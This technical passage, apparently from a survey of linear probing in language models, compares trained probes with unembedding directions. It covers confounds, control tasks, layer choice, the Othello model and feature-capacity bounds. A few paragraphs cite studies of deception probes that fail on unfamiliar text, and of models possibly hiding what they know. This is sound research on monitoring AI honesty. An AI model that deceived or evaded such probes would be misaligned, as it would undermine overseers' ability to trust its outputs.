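which means that the model's errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with every coordinate of $\lambda(x)$. Calibration in the usual sense isn't quite enough. In a calibrated model, "queen" follows in 70% of the contexts where the model gives it 70%, but the model could still overestimate "queen" in news reports and underestimate it in novels. A trained probe would correct for this by giving some weight to whatever distinguishes news from novels. Overconfidence does less harm. If the true log-odds were always half the model's, the trained probe would have the same direction as $\delta$ and half its length.

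Most labels describe the text itself, for example "this text is in French". The softmax formula doesn't connect such labels to any word pair, so the trained weights depend on how the representations of the labelled texts are distributed.

### The best weights for two groups of texts

Suppose that the final representations of English and French texts follow normal distributions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same covariance matrix $S$. (This $S$ describes contexts, unlike the earlier $\Sigma$, which describes the unembedding vectors of the vocabulary.) Let $d=\mu_1-\mu_0$ be the difference between the means and $m$ their midpoint. If there are equally many texts in each language, the log-odds of French are

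$$-\tfrac12(\lambda-\mu_1)^\top S^{-1}(\lambda-\mu_1)+\tfrac12(\lambda-\mu_0)^\top S^{-1}(\lambda-\mu_0)=(S^{-1}d)\cdot(\lambda-m)$$

The quadratic terms are the same for both languages, so they cancel and leave a linear probe with weights $S^{-1}d$ and a boundary that passes through the midpoint. This is linear discriminant analysis, and logistic regression converges to the same weights under these assumptions.

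These weights can differ from an unembedding direction, as in a toy model with two coordinates, language and gender. The language coordinate increases towards French, and the unembedding direction for English⇒French is (1, 0), so the word-based probe's output does not depend on gender.

### Confounded data

In the earlier case where French text is disproportionately about men, the means differ by $d=(2,1)$, with the gender coordinate increasing towards male. Since $S$ is the identity matrix, the trained weights are also $(2,1)$.

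A context at (0.4, −1) relative to the midpoint leans towards French and is about a woman. The unembedding direction scores it 0.4, which indicates French, but the trained probe scores it $2\times0.4-1=-0.2$, which indicates English.

For texts like those in the training data, English is actually the better guess, because only 45% of the texts at that point are French. The trained probe does worse when the relation between language and gender changes. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy of any weights $w$ with the boundary at the midpoint is

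$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot d}{2\sqrt{w^\top S w}}\right)$$

This gives the following accuracies, with the trained weights fixed at (2, 1):

| Texts in the test | Mean difference | Unembedding direction | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| French more often about men, as in training | (2, 1) | 84% | 87% |
| No relation between language and gender | (2, 0) | 84% | 81% |
| French more often about women | (2, −1) | 84% | 75% |

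Someone who tested both probes on a random held-out part of the training data would see only the first row and choose the trained probe. Using the mean-difference direction wouldn't help, because it is also (2, 1).

### Correlated noise

A trained probe can also give weight to gender when the labels have no relation to it. Let the means differ by $d=(2,0)$, so that French and English texts have the same average gender coordinate, but let the two coordinates be correlated within each language:

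$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1}d\approx(2.67,\,-1.33)$$

The negative weight on the gender coordinate reduces noise in the language score. Among texts in the same language, those with a higher gender coordinate tend to have a higher language coordinate. Subtracting half the gender coordinate removes this shared variation and lowers the variance of the language score from 1 to 0.75. Accuracy rises to 88%, from 84% with the unembedding direction. The weight of −1.33 does not imply that French texts are less often about men.

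In both examples, the cosine between the trained weights and the unembedding direction is 0.89, although the weights tilt towards gender in one and away from it in the other. You therefore can't tell from a reported cosine of 0.89 whether the labels were confounded.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. In one example, one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the two weights are equal in size. In another example, the channel without any signal gets twice the weight of the other.

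Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, with both classes together. For two equally large groups, this matrix is $S+\tfrac14dd^\top$, and

$$\left(S+\tfrac14dd^\top\right)S^{-1}d=\left(1+\tfrac14d^\top S^{-1}d\right)d$$

so the result is a multiple of the mean difference. In the correlated example, it turns (2.67, −1.33) into (4.67, 0), which correctly shows that the languages differ only in the first coordinate. In the confounded example, the result still points along (2, 1). Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit: no method of this kind can separate two processes that are correlated in the data.

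They tested the remedy on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. The weights from logistic regression without a penalty had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. After the transformation, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 for every version of logistic regression they tested.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, similarly argue that in language models, logistic regression tilts away from the direction of truth if another feature's direction isn't perpendicular to it. They propose using the mean-difference direction instead, and multiply it by $S^{-1}$ only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. This is sensible because the correction depends on noise that may have a different structure in other data. On an ordinary 80–20 split of true and false statements, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that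 logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, were the most accurate, while mean-difference probes did reasonably well.

### Is the unembedding direction an ideal probe?

Park and colleagues suggest that the unembedding direction "might be viewed as an ideal probing representation" because it contains no information about correlated off-target concepts. The confounded example supports this, as long as the word list doesn't introduce its own confound. But the correlated-noise example shows that a direction that contains no information about off-target concepts can still be less accurate than a trained probe, even when the labels have no confound.

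The scores a direction gives depend not only on the direction but also on $\lambda(x)$, which the model learned to compute from text that may contain the same correlations. If French text were mostly about men, a good model would give "roi" a higher probability than "reine" in many French contexts that don't mention anyone's gender. The gender direction would then score those contexts as male just because they are French. These scores would accurately reflect the model's predictions but would be a biased measure of what the text says about gender.

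One advantage of the unembedding direction over a trained probe is that, if the word pairs are parallel, its link to their log-odds holds in every context. A trained probe's weights depend on the texts used to fit them, so they have no such fixed meaning.

The unembedding direction can therefore fairly be called "ideal" for telling which word of a pair the model favours. For telling what language a text is in or whom it is about, the direction is one candidate among several, and its accuracy has to be measured on labelled texts. The French–Spanish test doesn't settle whether a trained probe would do better, because Park and colleagues' main experiments don't include one.

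### Truthfulness

For some concepts, such as truth, it isn't clear that there is an unembedding direction to compare with the probe. "France" completes a true statement after "Paris is in" and a false one after "Berlin is in", so the word alone doesn't determine whether the statement is true. This violates the assumption that the sampled word fixes the value of the concept, and no list of city and country names can provide counterfactual pairs for truth.

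The words "true" and "false" are an obvious alternative. Marks and Tegmark used them in a prompt that gives two statements about cities, each followed by the correct label "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then a third statement for the model to label. If both labels are single tokens, the difference between their unembedding vectors gives the log-odds of the model's answer exactly. But these log-odds measure which label the model is about to write, and that label may be wrong. After a statement with no request for a label, neither word is a likely continuation, so the score is weak evidence of whether the statement is true.

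What a model predicts can even be the opposite of what is true. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B considers "France" the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark computed the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log-probability that the model gives to its text:

| Statements | Plain | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| City is in country | 0.85 | −0.63 |
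| Spanish word means English word | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A probe that measured how probable a text is would appear to detect truth on the plain statements but would misclassify most of the negated ones.

Trained probes can use labels for truth directly, but they can also learn features that merely correlate with truth in their training data. According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not", possibly because the probes had learned such features. A trained truth probe therefore needs tests that could reveal what else it has learned.

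### Control tasks

A probe may simply memorise the answer for each word, which is why Li and Subramani repeated their fits with random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed this kind of check, which they call a *control task*:

1. Fit the probe to the real task, in their case to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and use it wherever the word occurs. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as in the real data.
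3. Fit the same kind of probe to the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They call the difference *selectivity*.

The random tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, an older network that produces a vector for each word in its context, with these results for four probes:

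| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the four probes are almost equally accurate. But the large non-linear probe can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe memorises less, though still a lot. Using fewer training sentences or a suitable L2 penalty also increased selectivity, but dropout (randomly setting some values to zero during training) didn't reliably do so.

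*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because the random task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests showed the opposite.

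A control task also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Copying succeeded more often for states from earlier positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and refitted the probes. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). The real probes' AUROC was higher than that of the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

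For a gender probe trained on sentences with names, the equivalent would be to give each name a random label that stays the same in every sentence. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it may only be recognising names. An unembedding direction doesn't need this check because nobody fits it to labelled texts. The corresponding check for an unembedding direction is the comparison with random or shuffled word pairs.

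High selectivity doesn't rule out a confound. In the toy example, the probe uses gender to predict language, and the representation does encode gender. Random labels would be hard to learn from two coordinates, so the probe would be highly selective but would still misclassify French texts about women.

### Balanced data and held-out topics

The most direct way to correct for a known confound is to balance it across the two sets of texts. If the English and French texts contain the same share of texts about men, the mean difference in the toy example becomes (2, 0). With $S$ equal to the identity matrix, the trained probe then points along the unembedding direction. Balancing doesn't change the weights in the correlated-noise example, where the means were already balanced.

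Making the off-target concept vary more within each group can also reduce the confound, even if the difference in means remains. If the mean difference stays at (2, 1) but the variance of the gender coordinate is 4 instead of 1, the best weights are (2, 0.25), so the probe relies on gender much less. On texts with no relation between language and gender, its accuracy would be within one percentage point of the unembedding direction's.

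Marks and Tegmark balanced their training data to separate truth from close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". In their statements about cities, associated names make a plain statement true but a statement with "not" false, so training on both kinds together makes association useless for predicting the label. They also built a set of non-factual texts that end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one, to check that a truth probe doesn't just detect probable text.

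Balancing only works for confounds that someone has thought of. Testing the probe on held-out topics can reveal others. For example, one can train the probe on statements about cities and test it on Spanish translations or comparisons of numbers. Setting aside a random fifth of the statements leaves the same template and subject matter in the training and test sets, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the failures on "not" as a reason for prioritizing performance on other kinds of data over performance on the training distribution.

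The choice of held-out data can matter a lot. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's representations of statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and found that true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two forms. A probe trained only on "larger" statements would therefore probably label true "smaller" statements as false and false ones as true, and testing it on randomly held-out "larger" statements would not reveal the problem. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both forms separated in the same direction.

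### Trained probes on unfamiliar text

A probe can do well on texts like its training data and fail on others. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested linear probes for deception on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC exceeded 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but the probes were very fragile when the texts changed. Adding varied writing styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4B and 27B models. Kumar concludes that the earlier failures came from narrow training data rather than from the linear form of the probe. The toy example suggests that varied training data helps partly because a probe gains less from relying on style when style varies widely within each class.

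*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result in which probes scored below chance on unfamiliar domains, averaging 0.376 across four models. The paper argues that the training data could explain such a score, even if the models hadn't learned to hide what they knew. If a model answers honestly in every training example, its answer always matches the true answer, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe will detect. The paper calls this "perfect aliasing". A probe that had learned to detect the model's answer would be wrong whenever the model lied, and its score would fall below 0.5 even if the model still represented the truth.

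An unembedding direction for "true" and "false" would have a similar problem, because it measures the answer the model is about to give. Separating truth from that answer requires training data that includes cases where the two differ, so more varied writing styles wouldn't help.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes also struggled with long contexts and conversations of several turns, and notes that such inputs are difficult for language models themselves. None of these studies compared its probes with an unembedding direction, so they don't show that word-based directions would classify unfamiliar texts any better.

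### Penalties and coordinates

Most trained probes use an L2 penalty, which changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. When the classes are equally large and the penalty is very strong, the weights of logistic regression become proportional to the mean difference $d$. As the penalty weakens, they move towards $S^{-1}d$. In the correlated-noise example, a stronger penalty therefore turns the probe from (2.67, −1.33) towards the unembedding direction. Haufe and colleagues found in their simulation that an L2 penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, still far below the values after their transformation. They warn against relying on a penalty to make weights interpretable.

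The effect of the penalty also depends on the model's coordinates. In a model with RMSNorm and separate input and output vectors, you can multiply the final gain of one coordinate by 10 and divide that coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10. Every logit stays the same. Suppose that you do this to the gender coordinate in the confounded example, where the trained weights were (2, 1):

- Without a penalty, the new weights are (2, 0.1). The smaller weight exactly compensates for the larger coordinate, so the predictions don't change.
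- With a very strong penalty, the weights follow the new mean difference, (2, 10). In the old coordinates this is a probe with weights (2, 100), which practically ignores language. Its accuracy on the training distribution is about 70% instead of 87%.

Tuning the penalty on held-out data would limit the damage. Scaling every coordinate to the same variance before fitting would undo this change, but not a change that mixes coordinates.

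*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes a representation $h$ into $Ah$, then a displacement $v$, such as the difference between two averages, becomes $Av$. Probe weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep the probe's scores the same. Similarly, unembedding vectors and final representations must be multiplied by different matrices to keep the logits the same.

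Displacements and probe weights are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but they are different kinds of objects. Yao and colleagues prove that no non-zero rule can turn one into the other consistently under every invertible $A$. Converting between them requires an inner product, and even then the conversion is guaranteed to be consistent only for rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. An L2 penalty has the same limitation because it measures the length of $w$ in the current coordinates. A mean difference requires no inner product, so it changes correctly under any $A$.

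They therefore argue that a claim about a linear representation should state which changes of coordinates count as mere changes of description. In their view, a quantity that changes when the model's parameters are rewritten without affecting its outputs describes the parameters and not the model. The cosine between a penalised probe and an unembedding direction is such a quantity, since multiplying a gain by 10 can change it.

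An unembedding direction assigns scores to final representations, so a change of coordinates transforms it in the same way as the weights of an unpenalised probe. Whether the two are parallel therefore does not depend on the coordinates. A mean-difference direction $d$ of final representations is a displacement, so comparing it with an unembedding direction requires an inner product. The covariance matrix $S$ can provide one, since $S^{-1}d$ transforms like probe weights.

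It is often simpler to compare the scores that the unembedding direction and the trained probe give to the same held-out texts, by calculating their correlation. For fixed probes, the correlation doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Reading the texts on which the two disagree may also show which off-target concept the trained probe has picked up.

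## Probing layers before the last

Many published probes use a vector from a middle layer instead of the final representation. A researcher can still compute that vector's dot product with an unembedding direction, but the theorem doesn't connect the result to any log-odds.

### What the later layers add

A transformer layer keeps the vector it receives and adds an update to it. In a model with $L$ layers, write $h_\ell$ for the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$, and $u_j$ for the update from layer $j$. The vector that enters the final normalisation is

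$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} u_j$$

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that any linear function of such a sum splits into one contribution from each part of the network. For a word pair with difference $\delta$, in a model with RMSNorm and gain $g$, the log-odds become

$$\log\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}(h_L)}\Big(h_\ell\cdot(g\odot\delta) + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} u_j\cdot(g\odot\delta)\Big)$$

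The first dot product is linear in $h_\ell$. The others generally aren't, because each update is computed by attention and a small non-linear network. Attention gathers information from other positions with weights that depend on the states. The divisor also depends on the updates, but it can't change the sign.

In a toy example, the earlier state is $(a, b, 0)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1, and "queen" minus "king" is $(0, 0, 1)$, ignoring normalisation. If the later layers write $2b$ into the third coordinate, the log-odds are $2b$. A linear probe on the earlier state can compute them exactly with the weights $(0, 2, 0)$, but not with $(0, 0, 1)$. If the later layers write the product $ab$ instead, the log-odds are 1 when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and −1 when they don't. No flat boundary in the earlier state separates these cases, so a linear probe there gets at most three of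 the four combinations right, even though the log-odds are exactly linear in the last state.

The state at an earlier layer may not contain the information yet. For example, if attention copies a person's gender from an earlier word to the last position in layer 20, the last position's state at layer 10 may not contain the gender. In that case, no probe on that state could recover it, however flexible.

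Changing an earlier state can also change the later updates. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights to the state at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes detected the change at that layer but no longer detected it a few layers later. When the researchers added the weights at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. If the later updates had stayed the same, the vector added at a single layer would have remained in the sum up to $h_L$. The paper attributes the disappearance to "self-repair" by later layers. However, probes at different layers have different weights, so they may miss a change that is still there.

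A linear probe can still work very well at an earlier layer, but this has to be measured for each model, layer and concept.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two methods try to read an earlier state as a prediction of the next word. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the output layer directly to $h_\ell$. For a word pair it gives

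$$\frac{h_\ell\cdot(g\odot\delta)}{\text{RMS}(h_\ell)}$$

This is the first term of the decomposition with a different divisor. It has the same sign as the model's log-odds only if the later updates don't outweigh that term. Using the logit lens therefore assumes that earlier layers already store their predictions in the coordinates that the output layer uses. This assumption is false in both versions of the toy model, where the logit lens gives log-odds of zero for every state.

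The *tuned lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the assumption. For each layer it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and passes $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ to the output layer. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's final ones. When the later layers write $2b$, the tuned lens can learn this and give the right log-odds. When they write $ab$ and all four combinations are equally common, the best fit is zero everywhere, because no linear map can approximate the product.

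A tuned lens is a trained probe whose labels are the model's own predictions, so it can also pick up correlations that just happen to hold in its training texts. Suppose $b$ is almost always 1 in those texts. Then $ab$ almost always equals $a$, and the tuned lens will learn to read $a$. On a text where $b$ is −1, it will favour "king" when the model favours "queen". So even if the lens agrees well with the model's output on ordinary text, that doesn't show that it follows the model's computation.

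Neither lens is designed to find concepts that the next word doesn't express. If a middle layer represents that a text is sarcastic but the next word will be "the" either way, either lens may give the same prediction for sarcastic and sincere texts. A probe trained on labelled texts could still tell them apart.

Reading earlier layers through the output layer can still be informative. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how accessible concepts were to a linear readout, treating the output layer and its normalisation as approximately linear. Across 24 families of binary concepts, a concept family's highest score at any layer predicted how strongly an added vector could change the output, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Because this result compares concepts, it helps predict which ones a researcher can steer, but it doesn't explain why some layers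 work better than others.

### Why do probes often work best in the middle?

Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs of linear structure apply to the last layer, but many experiments find the clearest linear structure earlier. In the studies they review, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. The middle layers are also best for political perspective. Linear probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the model. Researchers found non-linear representations of concepts most often in the last layer.

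These results don't contradict the theorem, because it is about the log-odds between next words, not properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment. In some of the results, probe accuracy levels off halfway through the layers and doesn't fall by the end, so they aren't evidence that the last layer is less linear.

The middle layers are not best for every concept. Martins and Dunn found that language was about equally easy to identify at the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

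According to Lee and colleagues, *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) tested six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, and found that probing and steering were most effective at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, gives some independent support. It selected layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, which also has 28 layers, for most combinations of method and task. For hallucination, though, the mean-difference method used layer 7 on one task and layer 19 on another.

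The exact layer number deserves little weight. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also has 28 layers, the layers selected for five methods on the same task ranged from 7 to 19, while their validation scores were all between 0.821 and 0.836.

Steering results are also a poor guide to where a concept is most linear. A vector added early can disappear, as in *Stories in Space*, while one added near the end leaves few layers to act on it. Steering would therefore tend to work better in the middle layers even if a probe were equally accurate at every layer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found that probes could separate sycophantic answers in several parts of the network, including some where steering worked less well. The signal was easiest to read in the attention heads, and steering worked best in a small number of these heads in the middle layers.

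### The Othello model

Lee and colleagues also cite a model that plays Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The model has 8 layers, 512 coordinates per state and one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but on games it hadn't seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

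The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and trained new linear probes on the same model:

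| Labels | Probe | First layer probed | Best layer | Last layer probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 63.4% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The difference has the same form as the product $ab$ in the toy model. Let $a$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $b$ be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. A disc is black exactly when $ab = 1$. If the state represents $a$ and $b$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but not the colour, while a non-linear probe can read the colour by computing the product.

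This also explains why the linear colour probe stopped near 75%. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53% of squares plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. So the colour probe probably learned to detect discs but learned almost nothing about their colour. Training one colour probe on black's turns and another on white's would have solved the problem, because black is always the current player in the first group and always the opponent in the second.

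The Othello model shows that a probing result can depend heavily on how researchers define the concept, but it is weaker evidence that middle layers are the most linear. Lee and colleagues describe it as a 7-layer model in which the mine/yours probe reaches 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. The model actually has 8 layers, and in the original results accuracy keeps rising after 99% and is still 99.5% at the last layer probed. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu also found no late drop in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), where accuracy rose from 90.8% to 99.5% and stayed there for the last three layers. The error rate of Li and colleagues' non-linear colour probes did rise at the end, from 1.7% at layer 7 to 4.6% at layer 8.

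The theorem couldn't have predicted these directions, because the output tokens are moves and no pair of moves differs only in who owns a particular square. To check whether the model used its representation of the board, Nanda and colleagues added the mine, yours or empty direction to its states and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. When they switched the owner of a disc, the model made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left its states unchanged. They had to alter several layers for this to work.

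They also applied the output layer to every earlier state, as in the logit lens. Predictions improved from layer to layer, but from about move 30 the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the complete board right. The model therefore can't be using only the board to find moves. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Even then, changing the board directions changed the predicted moves as expected.

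### Explanations for the mismatch

One explanation is that the last layer specialises in predicting the next word. Training requires the final representation to keep facts about the text only if they help give the right log-odds between tokens. A middle layer may need to keep other facts because later layers use them. This would explain why probe accuracy for sentiment falls towards the last layer. It is also compatible with the Othello results, since the board still matters for the next move at the last layer. A good test would measure probe accuracy for the same concept across layers in two sets of texts, one where the concept affects the next word and one where it doesn't. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall much more in the second set.

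Skean and colleagues (2025) used information theory, geometry and measures of stability to study why intermediate layers often give better general-purpose representations than the last layer. Lee and colleagues accept this as a proposed explanation of the quality of these representations, but say it doesn't explain why their structure should be linear, which they list as an open problem.

A more direct reason for linear structure is that the next layer can use the information with little computation. Every neuron in that layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so a matrix can extract a different set of linear features for each neuron. Nanda and colleagues offer this as a possible reason and leave a full explanation to future work. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that need little computation, and call it largely speculative.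 Such a tendency would favour linear structure wherever another layer reads the state. But the output layer also computes weighted sums, so this doesn't explain why the last layer should be worse for linear probes.

Merullo and colleagues found that relations tend to be linear when the related terms often occur together in the training data. This finding has more evidence behind it, but it doesn't explain which layer is best.

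### Storing features and reading them

The argument from cheap retrieval assumes that if a layer stores features linearly, the next layer can read them linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that these are separate properties. They describe a text by the values $z_1, \dots, z_m$ of $m$ features, such as how far it is about dogs or has a positive tone. A layer with $d$ neurons *represents* the features linearly if its state is

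$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is a fixed vector for feature $i$. The features are linearly *accessible* if each also has a probe vector $b_i$ such that $b_i\cdot h$ is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$.

A neuron can store two features linearly even when a linear probe can't read both of them from its value. Suppose the features $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the neuron's value is $z_1 + 2z_2$. The four combinations give the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the neuron's value determines both features. A threshold at 1.5 recovers $z_2$, but no single threshold recovers $z_1$, which is 1 when the neuron's value is 1 or 3 and 0 when it is 0 or 2.

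With more neurons, errors come from interference. Multiplying the state by $b_i$ gives

$$b_i\cdot h = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

so the probe for feature $i$ responds to every active feature $j$ whose vector isn't perpendicular to $b_i$. How much this matters depends on $k$, the largest number of features that can be active in one text. Garg and colleagues compare how many neurons a layer needs for $m$ features:

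- With a suitable non-linear decoder, a number of neurons proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. This is a known result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements. The decoder looks for the feature values with the smallest total absolute size that produce the observed state.
- With linear probes, a number proportional to $k^2\log m$ is enough.
- With linear probes, at least some multiple of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary, provided that $\varepsilon$ isn't too small.

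The constants are missing from this list, and those for the linear bounds depend on $\varepsilon$. The expressions can therefore show how fast each requirement grows but not how many neurons it takes. For a million features and natural logarithms, they have these values:

| Active features | Non-linear decoder, enough | Linear probes, necessary | Linear probes, enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
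| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

Going from 5 to 20 active features multiplies the value for the non-linear decoder by 3.5. For linear probes, it multiplies the lower bound by 7.6 and the upper bound by 16.

The proof of the upper bound uses random vectors, with $b_i = a_i$ for every feature. Every coordinate is $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, so the vectors have length one, and with enough neurons all dot products between different vectors are smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. At most $k$ features can interfere at once, so the total error stays below $\varepsilon$. Slightly more than $4k^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are enough for this construction. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 4,096 neurons, as in LLaMA-2 7B, about 8.9 million features are guaranteed to fit if at most four are active at once, but only about 28,000 if five are. With eight active, the guarantee falls to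 about 54, far fewer than the 4,096 features that would fit in perpendicular directions. These figures come from one worst-case guarantee, and more features could well fit in a real model.

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues put the products $b_i\cdot a_j$ in an $m \times m$ matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because every probe has to detect its own feature, but its rank can't exceed $d$. An earlier theorem shows that such a matrix must have large entries off the diagonal if $d$ is too small. They apply this to every sufficiently large group of features and find one probe that at least $2k$ other features interfere with. At least $k$ of these shift its score in the same direction, so the error is too large on a text where those $k$ are active. Adding an offset and an increasing activation function, as in one layer of neurons, doesn't improve the growth rate.

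A layer can hold far more linearly readable features than it has neurons, so a successful linear probe doesn't imply that its feature has its own neuron or a direction perpendicular to those of all other features. A probe tested on short, simple texts may face more interference on long ones, where more features are active.

The vector that stores a feature can also differ a lot from the best vector for reading it. For example, if "cat" has the storage vector $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has $(1, 1)$, the probes $(1, -1)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "happy" read both features perfectly, although the storage vectors are only 45° apart. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which each feature's storage and probe vectors are almost perpendicular, while the storage vectors of different features nearly coincide. If all these vectors have length close to one and the errors are small, each feature's storage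 and probe vectors must nearly coincide, and the storage vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

### Features on a circle

Some concepts don't fit this framework because their values don't lie along one direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year in circles at intermediate layers.

If the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle of radius one, about 51° apart, a linear probe along the direction of Monday gives a score of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold at 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the rest, and the same method works for each of the other days. A linear probe can also separate the weekend from the working week, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. It can't separate Tuesday and Thursday from the other days, because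 Wednesday lies between them.

A researcher who trained only a probe for "Monday" could get perfect accuracy without noticing that the days lie on a circle. Specifying a position on the circle takes two linear scores, one for each axis of the plane, so no single direction represents the day of the week.

In practice, a probe trained without a penalty can usually separate any group of days, including Tuesday and Thursday, by using small differences outside the plane, because there are only seven vectors in thousands of dimensions. High accuracy on a handful of words is therefore poor evidence about the shape of a representation. Plotting the averages for the seven days, or testing a probe on days left out of its training data, would give better evidence.

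Word pairs reveal the problem much faster. For the concept "next day", the differences for Monday and Tuesday and for Thursday and Friday point in almost opposite directions on the circle, with a cosine of −0.90. The differences for all seven days lead back to the start, so they add up to zero and their average has no direction. In a leave-one-out test, each difference would have a cosine of exactly −1 with the average of the other six.

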